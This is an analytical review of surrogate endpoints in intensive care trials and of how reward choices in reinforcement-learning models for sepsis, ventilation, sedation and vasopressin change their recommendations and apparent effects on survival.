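A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls a surrogate validated if a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence support the claim that "an effect on the surrogate endpoint predicts a specific clinical benefit". Because this definition concerns the effects of treatment, showing that patients with better values survive more often is not enough to validate a surrogate.

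### Why correlation across patients is not enough

Suppose half of a group of patients in shock have adequate blood pressure. Of these patients, 20% die, compared with 50% of the rest, so overall mortality is 35%. A new drug raises the share with adequate pressure to 80%. Its effect on mortality depends on why low pressure is associated with death.

| Situation | Mortality with adequate pressure | Mortality with low pressure | Overall mortality |
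|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Drug, if low pressure itself causes the extra deaths | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| Drug, if low pressure is only a sign of severe illness | 31% | 50% | 35% |
| Drug, if low pressure causes the extra deaths but the drug also adds 12 points to everyone's risk | 32% | 62% | 38% |

Patients with adequate blood pressure do better in every row, so we can't use the correlation to distinguish a drug that saves nine patients in a hundred from one that kills three.

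In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a stricter test. Its central condition, as *Informed decision‐making* presents it, is

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t))$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate of death at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the surrogate's history up to then, and $Z$ is the treatment group. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment group must add no information about the risk of death. Of the three drug rows, only the first passes. In the other two, patients with adequate pressure die more often if they took the drug.

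*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One weakness is that they ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. Comparing patients who happen to have the same blood pressure differs from setting their blood pressure in an experiment. A surrogate can satisfy the criteria even when the treatment's effect on it does not cause the effect on the outcome.

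The more practical test uses many randomized trials. The analyst estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival in each trial, then checks whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also tend to have larger effects on survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this trial-level surrogacy and notes that many medical articles claim to have found a surrogate without running this test. A model that predicts death from hospital records, like the one behind Peng and colleagues' reward, relies only on the correlation between the surrogate and survival across patients.

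### Better measurements, more deaths

In septic shock, the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. An early placebo-controlled study, *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, reported effects on the circulation and no substantial harm. López and colleagues (2004) then tested the drug in a larger trial of 797 patients in 124 intensive care units. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. By day 28, 59% of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on placebo, and the trial was stopped early.

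The drug group had more cardiovascular deaths, and the adverse events included heart failure and reduced cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute). Blood pressure depends on both cardiac output and the width of the blood vessels, so a drug that narrows the vessels can raise blood pressure while the organs receive less blood.

A reward for pressure could easily offset a harm of this size. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival, −100 for death and +1 for every four-hour step with the pressure in range. At γ = 1, a rise in mortality of ten percentage points lowers the expected return by 20 points. A drug that kept the pressure in range for 20 additional steps, a little over three days, would make up that loss.

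The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), though not conducted in intensive care, was an unusually direct test of a surrogate. After a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death. The investigators first gave antiarrhythmic drugs to 2,309 patients and then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired physiological response. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0% on placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

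Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. According to the abstract on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* page, the mechanism remained unknown. Physiological reasoning at the time would therefore not have led a designer to distrust this measurement.

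### Fluid that reversed shock

The FEAST trial is closer to the decisions of a sepsis model. It tested fluid boluses, which are large volumes given quickly, in children with fever and poor circulation in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reports on 3,141 children who received a bolus of albumin solution, a bolus of saline, or no bolus. Within 48 hours, 10.6% of the albumin group, 10.5% of the saline group and 7.3% of the no-bolus group had died. The gap remained at four weeks, when the death rates were 12.2%, 12.0% and 8.7%.

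*Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) found that shock had resolved within an hour in 43% of the children who received a bolus and in 32% of those who did not. Yet even among children whose shock had resolved, those who had received a bolus later died about twice as often. This comparison is uncertain (confidence interval for the relative risk 0.94 to 4.17), and it is no longer fully randomized, because the bolus influenced which children recovered from shock.

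Researchers disagree about how the fluid did harm. In Maitland and colleagues' analysis, most of the excess deaths came from cardiovascular collapse, which killed 4.6% of children given a bolus and 2.6% of those not given one. Levin, Cunnington and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the vital signs and blood tests in *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation* and found that boluses improved a cardiovascular score after one hour but worsened respiratory and neurological scores, and that the children's blood was more acidic a day later. They attribute the deaths to these changes. On either account, a reward based on circulation in the first hour would have favored the treatment that killed more children.

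The trial's figures give a rough limit on the reward for resolving shock. Per 100 children, boluses resolved shock within an hour in 11 more and led to 3.3 more deaths within 48 hours. Without discounting, boluses therefore have the higher expected return if the reward for resolving shock exceeds 3.3/11, or 30%, of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. If the reward for survival or death arrives 12 four-hour steps later, discounting lowers this limit to 27% at γ = 0.99 and 8% at γ = 0.9.

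A short record would also have missed part of the harm. According to *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children*, the risk of death fell more slowly in children who had received a bolus than in those who had not. This difference lasted for up to four days, and the excess deaths were not concentrated just after the bolus.

The size of the effect in FEAST may not carry over to adults in intensive care. The hospitals could ventilate patients only by hand and for a short time, and 57% of the children had malaria. Levin and colleagues note that many doctors in Europe and North America consider the result irrelevant to their patients for reasons like these. But those doctors mostly rely on the same early signs of better circulation that were misleading in FEAST.

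### Lower blood sugar and the limits of patient records

High blood sugar in intensive care is associated with more deaths, and by 2009 many professional organizations recommended lowering it to near normal. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested this advice in 6,104 adults at 42 hospitals. The trial compared a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre with a target of 180 or less. Blood sugar averaged 115 under the lower target and 144 under the higher one. By day 90, 27.5% of patients under the lower target had died, compared with 24.9% under the higher one.

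Dangerously low blood sugar, at 40 or below, occurred in 6.8% of patients under the tight target and in 0.5% of the others. Time spent in intensive care, on a ventilator and on dialysis hardly differed between the groups, so these other intermediate measures did not reveal the harm. The result implies that a reward should not always favor lower blood sugar. It does not contradict the glucocorticoid model's penalty for a level of 280 instead of 180, because the trial never compared those levels.

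NICE-SUGAR also illustrates why patient records rarely reveal that a surrogate is misleading. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference in blood sugar was about 54 times its standard error, while the difference in mortality was only 2.3 times its standard error. With 60 patients instead of 6,000, those ratios would be about 5 and 0.2. A sepsis model has to estimate the effects of 25 treatments in hundreds of states, so it has far fewer than 6,000 patients for most combinations. It can quickly learn how a treatment affects a measurement, which is why intermediate rewards are added, but the records contain too few deaths to show whether improving that measurement helps patients survive.

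### A benefit with few early signs

A good treatment can also look unremarkable at first. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs fill with fluid and stiffen. Doctors traditionally set ventilators to deliver large breaths to these patients. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, compared large breaths of 12 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight with small breaths of 6 mL per kilogram. The trial stopped after 861 patients because mortality was 39.8% with large breaths and 31.0% with small ones, according to *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000).

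*Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, by Wiedemann and Arroliga, who both took part in the study, describes how the measurements changed over time. Carbon dioxide in the blood, which ventilation is supposed to remove, was slightly higher with small breaths (40 to 45 mmHg against 35 to 40). Creatinine, a waste product used in the kidney part of the SOFA score, was the same in both groups for four days and then diverged. The survival curves separated gradually over 28 days.

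A model rewarded for low carbon dioxide would thus have learned to give large breaths, and one rewarded for creatinine over a 72-hour record would have earned the same reward with either size. Interleukin-6, a protein that signals inflammation, did match the survival result, falling more in the first days with small breaths. It is closer to the mechanism by which overstretched lungs are thought to damage other organs, but sepsis records seldom include it.

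### How well SOFA tracks survival

The SOFA score has better support than any single measurement, because researchers have tested it at the level of trials. In *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) collected 87 trials in adult intensive care that reported both SOFA and mortality. For each trial, they calculated how much the two groups differed in SOFA (in standard deviations) and in the log-odds of death. They fitted a line through the results, giving larger trials more weight.

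| SOFA measure | Trials | Rise in log-odds of death per standard deviation (95% interval) | Share of the mortality effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

de Grooth and colleagues therefore recommend the change in SOFA over the score on a fixed day. The case for this is weaker than 32% against 3% suggests. The two rows come from largely different trials, and their intervals overlap. If the starting score explained the gap, correcting the fixed-day results for it should have helped, but when the team tried this, the share explained was 1%. Even at 32%, about two thirds of the variation in mortality effects has some other source. Most of the trials were also small, with a median of 64 patients.

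The article states that a one-point difference in the change in SOFA corresponds to an odds ratio for death of 2. This appears to be a mistake, because the slope of 0.70 is per standard deviation, which is 2.64 points. One point then corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^{0.70/2.64}$, or 1.3. At the trials' median mortality of 28%, a treatment that improves SOFA by one point would be expected to lower mortality by about 5 percentage points, with a range of roughly 2 to 8.

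These 5 percentage points are several times the 0.3 to 1.25 that the undiscounted reward functions for brain injury, sepsis and glucocorticoids assign to a SOFA point. But the 5 points are a forecast of lives saved, while the 0.3 to 1.25 points are the loss of survival that a one-point better score offsets in the reward. If the reward already includes survival, adding the forecast counts the same lives twice. De Grooth and colleagues point out that less organ failure may be worth something in itself, which would justify some extra weight, but a meta-regression cannot determine how much.

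Deaths also distort the average score. Suppose two of ten patients score 16 and the other eight score 6, for an average of 8. If the two sickest die and drop out of the data, the average falls to 6 although nobody has improved. Giving the dead the maximum score of 24 raises the average to 9.6. Only a minority of the 87 trials described how they handled deaths. A reward function has the same problem if penalties for organ failure stop at death and the penalty for death is small or heavily discounted.

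### The revised score

In 2025 an expert group proposed SOFA-2, which keeps the six organ systems but updates the thresholds and includes newer drugs and devices. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* notes that the distribution of points has shifted, mainly for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. A weight chosen for the old score may therefore not suit the new one.

Validation of SOFA-2 has so far tested how well it predicts death. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* gives the main result as an area under the curve of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for SOFA. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. The outcome was death in intensive care, and *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* objects that this misses deaths after discharge. The original validation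 also did not check whether the same score means the same risk on different days, which matters for any reward based on changes from step to step. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, it did not look at sepsis separately either. The 0.02 improvement in prediction is welcome, but it doesn't show whether treatments that improve SOFA-2 save lives.

### Lactate and skin perfusion

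The SOFA evidence does not extend to lactate, which had most of the weight in the 2017 sepsis reward. The first ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, published in 2019, compared two targets for the early treatment of septic shock. In one group, doctors aimed for a normal or steadily falling lactate, and in the other, for a normal capillary refill time, which is how long skin takes to regain its color after being pressed. Fewer patients died in the capillary refill group, though the difference could be due to chance.

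The second trial, from 2025, compared personalized treatment guided by capillary refill with usual care. The guided group did better on a combined outcome of death, duration of organ support and length of hospital stay, but 28-day mortality was almost identical in the two groups. Lactate can still serve as a warning sign, but the two trials give a designer little reason to treat a fall of 1 millimole per litre as worth 5 percentage points of survival.

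### What deserves weight in a reward

Potential-based shaping requires only a measure that predicts survival, so it can use SOFA-2, lactate or a predicted risk of death, even if these are poor surrogates for survival. Any other reward for physiological improvement can change the choice of treatment, so it needs evidence from trials.

Evidence that a short-term measurement predicts survival applies to that measurement under a particular treatment. Fluid, norepinephrine and 546C88 can all raise blood pressure, and a reward that depends only on blood pressure gives them equal credit for the same rise. For fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, the change in SOFA score is the measurement that most deserves some weight in the reward. Its cardiovascular component should be left out, because the vasopressor dose itself raises it. The support for using the rest of the score is still indirect, since de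 Grooth and colleagues pooled trials of drugs, devices, nutrition and ventilator settings, and any one treatment may be an exception.

For blood pressure and blood sugar, it is better to penalize dangerous values than to reward every further improvement. NICE-SUGAR gives no reason to reward lowering blood sugar from 144 to 115 mg/dL, but a penalty for levels below 40 mg/dL is easy to defend.

Rewards should measure improvement over days. The harm in FEAST took about four days to show fully, the difference in creatinine in the ARDS trial took about as long to appear, and the SOFA trials measured change over days rather than hours. A single reward for the change between the first day and, say, the seventh would match this evidence better than a reward every four hours. It would also need a γ close to 1. Seven days are 42 four-hour steps, after which a reward keeps 66% of its weight at γ = 0.99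 and about 1% at γ = 0.9. Patients who die before the seventh day should get the worst score, and those who go home before then should get a good one, so that neither group drops out of the comparison.

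## What happens to recommendations when the reward changes?

To see how much the reward matters, researchers train several policies on the same patient records, changing only the reward, and compare the treatments the policies recommend. *medR* cites a 2024 study by Roggeveen and colleagues as a warning that small changes in a reward's weights can change a policy profoundly. Three studies from 2026 provide more detail, one on sedation, one on three intensive care tasks and one on sepsis.

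Comparing the policies is harder than training them, because a policy has an unfair advantage when researchers score it with its own training reward. For a common measure, the 2026 studies use agreement with doctors, the outcomes of patients whose care was closer to what a policy recommended, or a separate reward. Each measure can favor a policy for reasons unrelated to patients' welfare, so a finding is more trustworthy if it holds under several.

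### Pain relief with and without a penalty for death

Patients in intensive care often need opioids for pain and sedatives such as propofol, and too much of either can kill. Earlier models for choosing these doses did not reward survival. For example, in work published by 2023, Eghbali and colleagues trained a sedation model on the records of 1,757 patients, using a reward that depended on mean arterial pressure.

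Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, examined the risk of rewarding only a short-term goal. From 47,144 stays in the Boston database, they trained two policies to set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other types of sedative, and kept a fifth of the stays for testing. The algorithm penalized doses far from those the doctors gave, and γ was 0.99. For a stay of $T$ hours, the reward at hour $t$ is

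$$r_t = -\frac{w_p}{T}\cdot\frac{p_t}{p_{max}} \;-\; w_m\,\mathbb{1}[t=T-1]\;m$$

where $p_t$ is the pain the patient reports, $p_{max}$ is the top of the pain scale, and $m$ is 1 if the patient dies within 30 days of discharge and 0 otherwise. The pain-only policy has $w_m = 0$. The joint policy has $w_m = 10\,w_p$.

On average, both policies stayed close to the doctors' doses. But deaths were more common among patients whose doses came closer to the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1) and less common among those whose doses came closer to the joint policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many chronic illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and restricted propofol, while the joint policy reduced opioids and used more propofol. Neither policy's inputs included diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of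 chronic illness in the rest of the record.

The change in reward therefore changed the doses, but the correlations are weak evidence that it would save lives. Romero-Hernández and Camara did not adjust the correlations for how ill the patients were. Agreement with the joint policy was also more strongly associated with low pain than agreement with the pain-only policy was. If the correlations measured the effect of the doses, the pain-only policy should have done best on pain. Perhaps doctors' doses resemble the joint policy mainly in patients who are less ill, and so have less pain and a lower risk of death. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list confounding among the limitations.

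They made the penalty for death larger than that for pain so that no reduction in pain could outweigh a death. This is true without discounting, when relief from maximum pain throughout the stay offsets 10 percentage points of survival. With discounting, the penalty for death shrinks as the stay gets longer, while pain in the first hours keeps nearly all its weight. Seen from the first hour, complete relief offsets a loss of survival of

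$$\frac{1}{10\,\gamma^{T-1}}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

| Length of stay | Survival offset by complete relief, γ = 1 | Survival offset by complete relief, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| 3 days | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| 7 days | 10 percentage points | 26 percentage points |
| 14 days | 10 percentage points | 83 percentage points |

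For stays of about 15 days or longer, complete pain relief outweighs the difference between certain survival and certain death. Real differences in pain are much smaller, and lowering pain by a tenth of the scale offsets a tenth as large a drop in the chance of survival. For a one-week stay, that drop is still 2.6 percentage points, even though the policy is meant to put survival first.

### Survival, physiology or both

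*medR* compares rewards in three tasks, all with one-hour steps and γ = 0.99:

- fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis
- ventilator settings for 2,168 patients
- the intensity of continuous dialysis for 857 patients

For sepsis and ventilation, the algorithm considers only treatments that doctors gave reasonably often in similar states. For dialysis, where the dose is continuous, it learns values only from doses in the records.

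The survival-only reward is +100 for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for death. The physiology-only reward depends on SOFA in the sepsis task, on a set of ventilation measurements in the second task and on estimated kidney function in the third. A combined reward includes both. *medR*'s own reward, which language models wrote, depends on physiology and treatment intensity but not on survival.

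*medR* compared all the policies on one scale using off-policy evaluation with another reward, generated by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that had no part in the training. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' own treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
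| Survival and physiology | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR* (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In sepsis and ventilation, the survival-only policy scores lowest of the trained policies. In dialysis, it is a close second to *medR*, but the confidence intervals of all four policies overlap almost completely. This overlap is unsurprising, because only a tenth of the 857 patients were available for testing.

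The designers report that *medR* scores 77.3% higher than the doctors in sepsis, 66.7% higher in ventilation and 60.3% higher in dialysis. By the same calculation, the survival-only policy scores 60.1% higher than the doctors in dialysis. These percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and adding a constant to every score would change them. The scores also cannot be converted into survival, so a gain of 42 points in sepsis could correspond to many lives saved or none.

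The second measure is how often a policy chooses the same treatment as the doctors did for patients who survived. In sepsis, the survival-only policy matches the doctors' choice in 25.4% of steps, the physiology-only and combined policies both in 27.5%, and *medR* in 27.7%. In ventilation and dialysis, the differences between the three conventional rewards are small compared with the variation between training runs. When patients who died are included, the survival-only policy matches the doctors slightly more often than the combined policy in ventilation, and slightly more often than the physiology-only policy in dialysis.

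The doctors' own treatment has the worst DeepSeek-R1 score in all three tasks. Either the score is wrong about the doctors, or agreement with them is a poor sign of quality.

The choice of γ also puts the survival-only reward at a disadvantage, because it discounts survival much more heavily than short-term physiology. With one-hour steps and γ = 0.99, a survival reward 72 hours away loses about half its weight, while a reward for physiology in the next hour loses only 1%. The ventilation task includes patients who spent up to 14 days on a ventilator, and a reward that far away keeps only 3.4% of its weight. Dialysis patients could stay for up to 60 days, so the +100 for survival can be worth as little as 0.00005 at the first decision. With γ = 0.9999, a reward 60 days away would keep 87% of its weight, and the survival-only policy might do better.

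### Should mortality judge the reward instead of being the reward?

*medR* concludes more broadly from these results that mortality should be used to judge a reward but should not be part of it. The distinction comes from an evolutionary account of rewards, in which hunger guides an animal from moment to moment but is a useful drive only if it helps the animal survive. Likewise, *medR* argues, a program with limited data may learn better from a reward that differs from its final goal.

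Their main reason is that survival is a noisy signal of how good the treatment was. They also object that a reward based on survival brings in hindsight, because the outcome is unknown when the doctor chooses a dose. This objection is weak because every delayed reward depends on later events, including a reward for a lower SOFA score tomorrow, and the finished policy still uses only what doctors know at the time.

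In *medR*, language models write 20 candidate rewards for each task. The designers then choose among them by three criteria: how well the total reward tracks the outcome, whether it relies on recent measurements, and whether it favors improvement with little treatment. The outcome score for a patient with $T$ steps is

$$G = \mathbb{1}[\text{survival}] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|S_t - S_{base}| < 2\,\big]$$

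where $S_t$ is the SOFA score at step $t$ and $S_{base}$ is the score on admission. A stable SOFA score therefore counts as much as survival. A patient who dies after a stay with a constant score of 14 gets a $G$ of 1. A survivor whose score falls from 10 to 6 within an hour and stays there gets barely more, because an improvement of two points or more counts as instability. The accompanying text mentions only increases in SOFA, so the absolute value may be a mistake.

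A reward that tracks the outcome more closely also doesn't necessarily produce a policy that scores better on another reward. In sepsis, a reward that GPT-5 wrote from a single prompt correlated more strongly with $G$ than *medR*'s own reward did (0.73 against 0.68), but the policy trained on it scored lower than *medR* on the DeepSeek-R1 reward (−28.7 against −12.4). If mortality is the standard for judging rewards, this disagreement is a reason to doubt the DeepSeek-R1 reward.

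Another reason is that the designers rely on a language model's reward for their main comparison, even though they conclude that language models are unsuitable as a direct source of rewards and that the reward code that these models write without further structure is consistently poor. Language models may encode similar standards of good physiology, so a reward from one may give high scores to policies trained on rewards from others. The ventilation results are consistent with this, since every policy trained on a language model's reward outscored every policy trained on a conventional one. The sepsis results are not, because the SOFA reward came close to *medR* and beat the other language models' rewards.

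*medR*'s reward also says little about the course of an illness, because its physiology term telescopes to the difference between the final and initial potentials. The sepsis example printed in the article shows how little the final state is worth. The potential lies between 0 and 1 and halves every 48 hours, in addition to the discounting. Seen from the first hour, the most that a good final state can add is therefore

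$$0.99^{24}\times 0.5^{24/48} = 0.56 \text{ after 24 hours}, \qquad 0.99^{72}\times 0.5^{72/48} = 0.17 \text{ after 72 hours.}$$

The reward also subtracts a penalty for every hour of treatment. For the lowest dose level of either fluid or vasopressor, the penalty is 0.0625 per hour, so three hours at that level (0.19) outweigh the whole difference between the worst and best possible condition at hour 72. For long records, the best policy under this reward would withhold nearly all treatment. The learned policy recommends lower doses than policies trained on the conventional rewards but does not go that far, presumably because the algorithm is limited to treatments that doctors often gave. The designers present the lower doses as a safety advantage, but the penalty would lower doses whether or not patients benefited.

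Scarce data are a good reason to give a model feedback before the end of the record, but not to remove survival from its goal. The comparison doesn't test the obvious alternative of adding *medR*'s potential to a survival reward as potential-based shaping, which would give feedback every hour without changing the best policy.

### A reward learned from doctors' notes

Tan and colleagues also wanted a broader goal than survival, but they used a language model instead of writing the goal by hand. The model scored 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis in the Boston database from 1 to 5, based on their discharge summaries. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, with 1 for a rapid and possibly avoidable death. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 are for survivors with a poor, partial or good recovery. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores matched those of three doctors almost as closely as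 the doctors' scores matched one another.

A neural network then learned a reward for each combination of state and treatment, so that stays with higher scores would have higher total rewards. If two stays have total rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, the estimated probability that the first is better is

$$P(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Training pushes the totals further apart when the scores differ more. The step from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival, counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, which separates a partial recovery from a good one. The reward therefore trades off survival against the quality of recovery, even though nobody chose a number for that trade-off.

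Tan and colleagues trained four policies with the same algorithm, four-hour steps and γ = 0.99, changing only the reward. The four rewards were the one learned from notes, one based only on survival, one that combines survival with SOFA and lactate, and one based on NEWS2. NEWS2 is an early warning score from 0 to 20 that adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

The NEWS2 reward has a serious flaw, since it gives a higher return for a death within four hours than for survival after three days of moderately abnormal vital signs. At each step before the last, it deducts the NEWS2 score divided by 20. The last step brings −1 for death and 0 for survival. A patient whose score stays at 5 therefore loses 0.25 per step before the last. At γ = 0.99, the return is −3.9 if this patient survives an 18-step record, but −1 for a patient who dies at the first step.

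To compare the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations. They then estimated how outcomes changed with this distance, adjusting for age, SOFA, lactate, chronic illness and other signs of severity. They did not use off-policy evaluation because the policies had different rewards. That is a good reason not to score each policy with its own reward, but they could have scored all four on survival.

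The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance from a policy increases by one standard deviation. A policy looks better if greater distance from it is associated with more deaths, fewer days without organ support and slower recovery from shock.

| Policy | Log-odds of death | Days alive without organ support in the first week | Hours until shock resolves | Fluid per step, in mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
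| Learned from notes | 0.48 | −0.84 | 7.8 | 60.7 |
| Survival only | 0.50 | −0.62 | 5.1 | 17.8 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.50 | −0.64 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 | −0.49 | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Random treatment | −0.01 | 0.21 | −4.2 | 14.5 |

The first three policies have almost the same association with mortality, and the NEWS2 policy has a weaker one, as expected given its flaw. Adding SOFA and lactate to a survival reward made almost no difference to any outcome in the table. The policy learned from notes differs most from the others on organ support, shock and fluid.

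The random policy shows why these associations are hard to interpret. Random dosing cannot be good treatment, yet patients whose doses were further from the random policy recovered from shock 4.2 hours sooner. A likely explanation is that patients who need no treatment recover quickly and are also far from the random policy. Dose levels run from 0 to 4, so a random level is on average 2 levels away from no treatment but only 1.2 from a medium dose.

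Confounding by severity can make a policy that recommends low doses look better than it is, because patients whose treatment differs greatly from its recommendations tend to be sicker, and adjustment accounts only for the recorded part of this difference in severity. The policy learned from notes favored minimal treatment for milder cases, so its strong association with fluid use may reflect only that patients who received little fluid were close to its recommendations.

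Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, retraining the policies there. The policy learned from notes again had the strongest association with organ support and shock, but its lead over the survival-only policy was smaller and the confidence intervals overlapped. The NEWS2 policy fell from second place to last among the trained policies for recovery from shock. The random policy's association with mortality was now 0.24, compared with 0.31 for the NEWS2 policy, so this analysis cannot settle which reward is best.

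### Counting days off the ventilator

A simpler way to reward recovery is to count the days patients spend alive and off a ventilator. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) combine these ventilator-free days with physiological targets in a model for ventilator settings. They argue that this is a more meaningful goal than a single reward for survival.

Trials usually count ventilator-free days over 28 days and give patients who die a zero, so the measure sets a trade-off between survival and speed of recovery. Suppose 80% of patients survive with one treatment and come off the ventilator after 18 days, for an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 ventilator-free days. With another treatment, 70% survive and come off after 12 days, for an average of 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. The second treatment scores higher, although ten more patients in every hundred die. Doctors can see and discuss this trade-off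 more easily than the one hidden in γ.

*medR* considered this reward for its ventilation task but found that the reward gave too little feedback in that task's patients for efficient training. A reward that works in one hospital's records may therefore need changes for another's.

### Starting vasopressin earlier

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 232 hospitals to study when to start vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors may add it when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. The researchers trained a model called OVISS on 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The reward combines hospital mortality with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose, and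 γ is 0.99.

OVISS recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for doctors. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, criticize the reward, which deducts 20 points for a death and adds 1 point for a reduction in norepinephrine. Many small reductions can therefore outweigh a death, and discounting lowers the number needed. A death penalty at the end of a 120-hour record is worth 6.0 points at the first decision, about as much as six early reductions. At γ = 0.95, which Kalimouttou and colleagues also tried, it is worth 0.04 points, far less than one reduction.

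Vasopressin allows doctors to lower the norepinephrine dose, so starting it can earn reward even if the patient is no more likely to survive. A lower norepinephrine dose can also reduce the circulation part of the SOFA score, which earns further reward. The high share of patients for whom OVISS recommends vasopressin may partly reflect these rewards, but the published results do not separate their effect from a real benefit.

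Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with other settings. With γ = 0.95, the odds ratio for death changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11), while the policy's score on the reward stayed about the same. The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for all parts of the reward. These results don't prove that the original settings were better, because the intervals at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 overlap. But they do show that a policy's association with mortality can change even when its score on the model's own reward is stable.

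Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and ask for the opposite test, in which the other rewards can never total more than the penalty for death. They also suggest trying γ between 0.5 and 0.7, because they consider all values from 0.90 to 0.99 to strongly favor long-term rewards. But with one-hour steps, γ = 0.90 already reduces a reward 24 hours away to 8% of its weight. Testing lower values could show which recommendations depend on immediate effects, but would show almost nothing about survival.

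Randomized trials give some reason for caution about the 19% reduction. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant effect on mortality, and Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test the model's timing. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a closer test, the VASSPR trial, which compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until 0.4. A benefit from the lower threshold would support earlier treatment in general, but not the model's choices for individual patients.

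### Which findings survive a change of yardstick?

The best-supported finding is that the reward can change which drugs a model recommends and at what doses. Researchers can see this in the recommendations without estimating what would have happened to the patients. The sedation policies chose different drugs for the same patients, and *medR*'s penalty on treatment led to lower doses. But the size of the change varies, and adding SOFA and lactate to a survival reward barely altered the associations that Tan and colleagues measured.

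*medR*'s finding that a survival-only reward produces the worst policy is less well supported. In sepsis, it rests on a large difference in the DeepSeek-R1 score and a difference of two percentage points in agreement with doctors. In Tan and colleagues' analysis, which covers the same disease and uses the same Boston database, the survival-only policy has as strong an association with mortality as any other. The two studies also use different time steps and algorithms, so the choice of evaluation measure may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Still, no one has shown that leaving survival out of the reward reduces mortality.

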